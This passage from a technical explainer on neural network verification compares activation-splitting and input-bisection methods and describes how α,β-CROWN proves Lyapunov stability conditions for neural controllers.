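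Activation splitting can use the correlation if the verifier updates the twin's bounds after each split, as in the running example. Ten pairs of first-layer twins then have at most 1,024 sign combinations. Without that update, the verifier may have to split on all 20 neurons separately, which gives about a million combinations.

Bunel and colleagues' results for the activation-splitting methods fit this explanation. BaBSR did poorly because it doesn't solve linear programs to update the neurons' bounds, and its score ignores the effect of a split on correlated neurons. reluBaB updates all the bounds but takes too long to do so. BaBSRL is a compromise that solves linear programs for only one layer after each split. It did better than both, and MIPplanet, the mixed-integer method, did best.

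Trained networks rarely contain exact twins, and Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that random weights may not represent real use. TwinStream is best understood as showing that bisection can fail even when there are few inputs.

### Curved functions and control problems

Networks with few inputs, especially in control, often contain functions other than ReLU. Input bisection still works on these networks if the verifier can bound those functions. In their 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues list tanh, sigmoid, sine, division and multiplication among the operations the tool can bound.

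Between 0 and π, sine bends downwards, so the straight line joining the endpoints of its graph on an interval is a lower bound and a tangent is an upper bound. Between −π and 0, the roles are reversed. The joining line is off by at most h²/8 on an interval of width h, so halving the interval cuts that limit to a quarter. For an unstable ReLU neuron, the corresponding limit is h/4, so halving the interval only halves it. Smooth functions can therefore benefit even more from narrower intervals, but an input cut narrows the intervals substantially only if there are few free parameters.

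Many control problems meet that condition because their inputs are the state variables of a machine, such as positions and speeds. A common task is to prove that a controller always brings the system back to a target state. Engineers do this with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system approaches the target. With g(x) as the state that follows x, the verifier has to prove

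V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

This condition only needs to hold where V is below some limit ρ, and that region is usually not a box. Li and colleagues therefore enclose it in a box and use α,β-CROWN to prove that, for every state x in the box, either V falls by the required amount and the next state stays in the box, or V(x) is at least ρ. The tool bisects the state variables and stops splitting a subbox once its bounds prove that one of these alternatives holds throughout the subbox.

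Two difficulties from earlier examples also arise here. First, both sides of the inequality are zero at the target, so the margin is zero and bisection could continue forever there. To avoid this, Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance, 10^(−6) in one example, or exclude a small region around the target. Second, if V is a neural network, the condition compares two outputs of the same network, often for similar inputs. Relaxing the outputs separately can lose the relation between them, much as it does on TwinStream. With two state variables, as in Li and colleagues' oscillator example, the verifier can often handle the extra cuts.

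Training can also make the proof easier. Li and colleagues' method computes α,β-CROWN bounds on subboxes during training, adjusts the networks to improve those bounds, and splits the subboxes that remain unproved. For a simulated quadrotor, the resulting model was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

Some control problems have many more inputs than state variables. A proof that nearby trajectories converge takes both a state and a displacement from it, which doubles the number of inputs. Planning takes one input per control at each future step, so a 20-step plan with two controls has 40 inputs. With equal weights, bisecting one of those 40 inputs narrows a first-layer neuron's interval by 1.25%, compared with 25% for two state variables. α,β-CROWN can also split the input ranges of the nonlinear functions inside the network, which Li and colleagues present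 as a way to complete a proof without bisecting the inputs.
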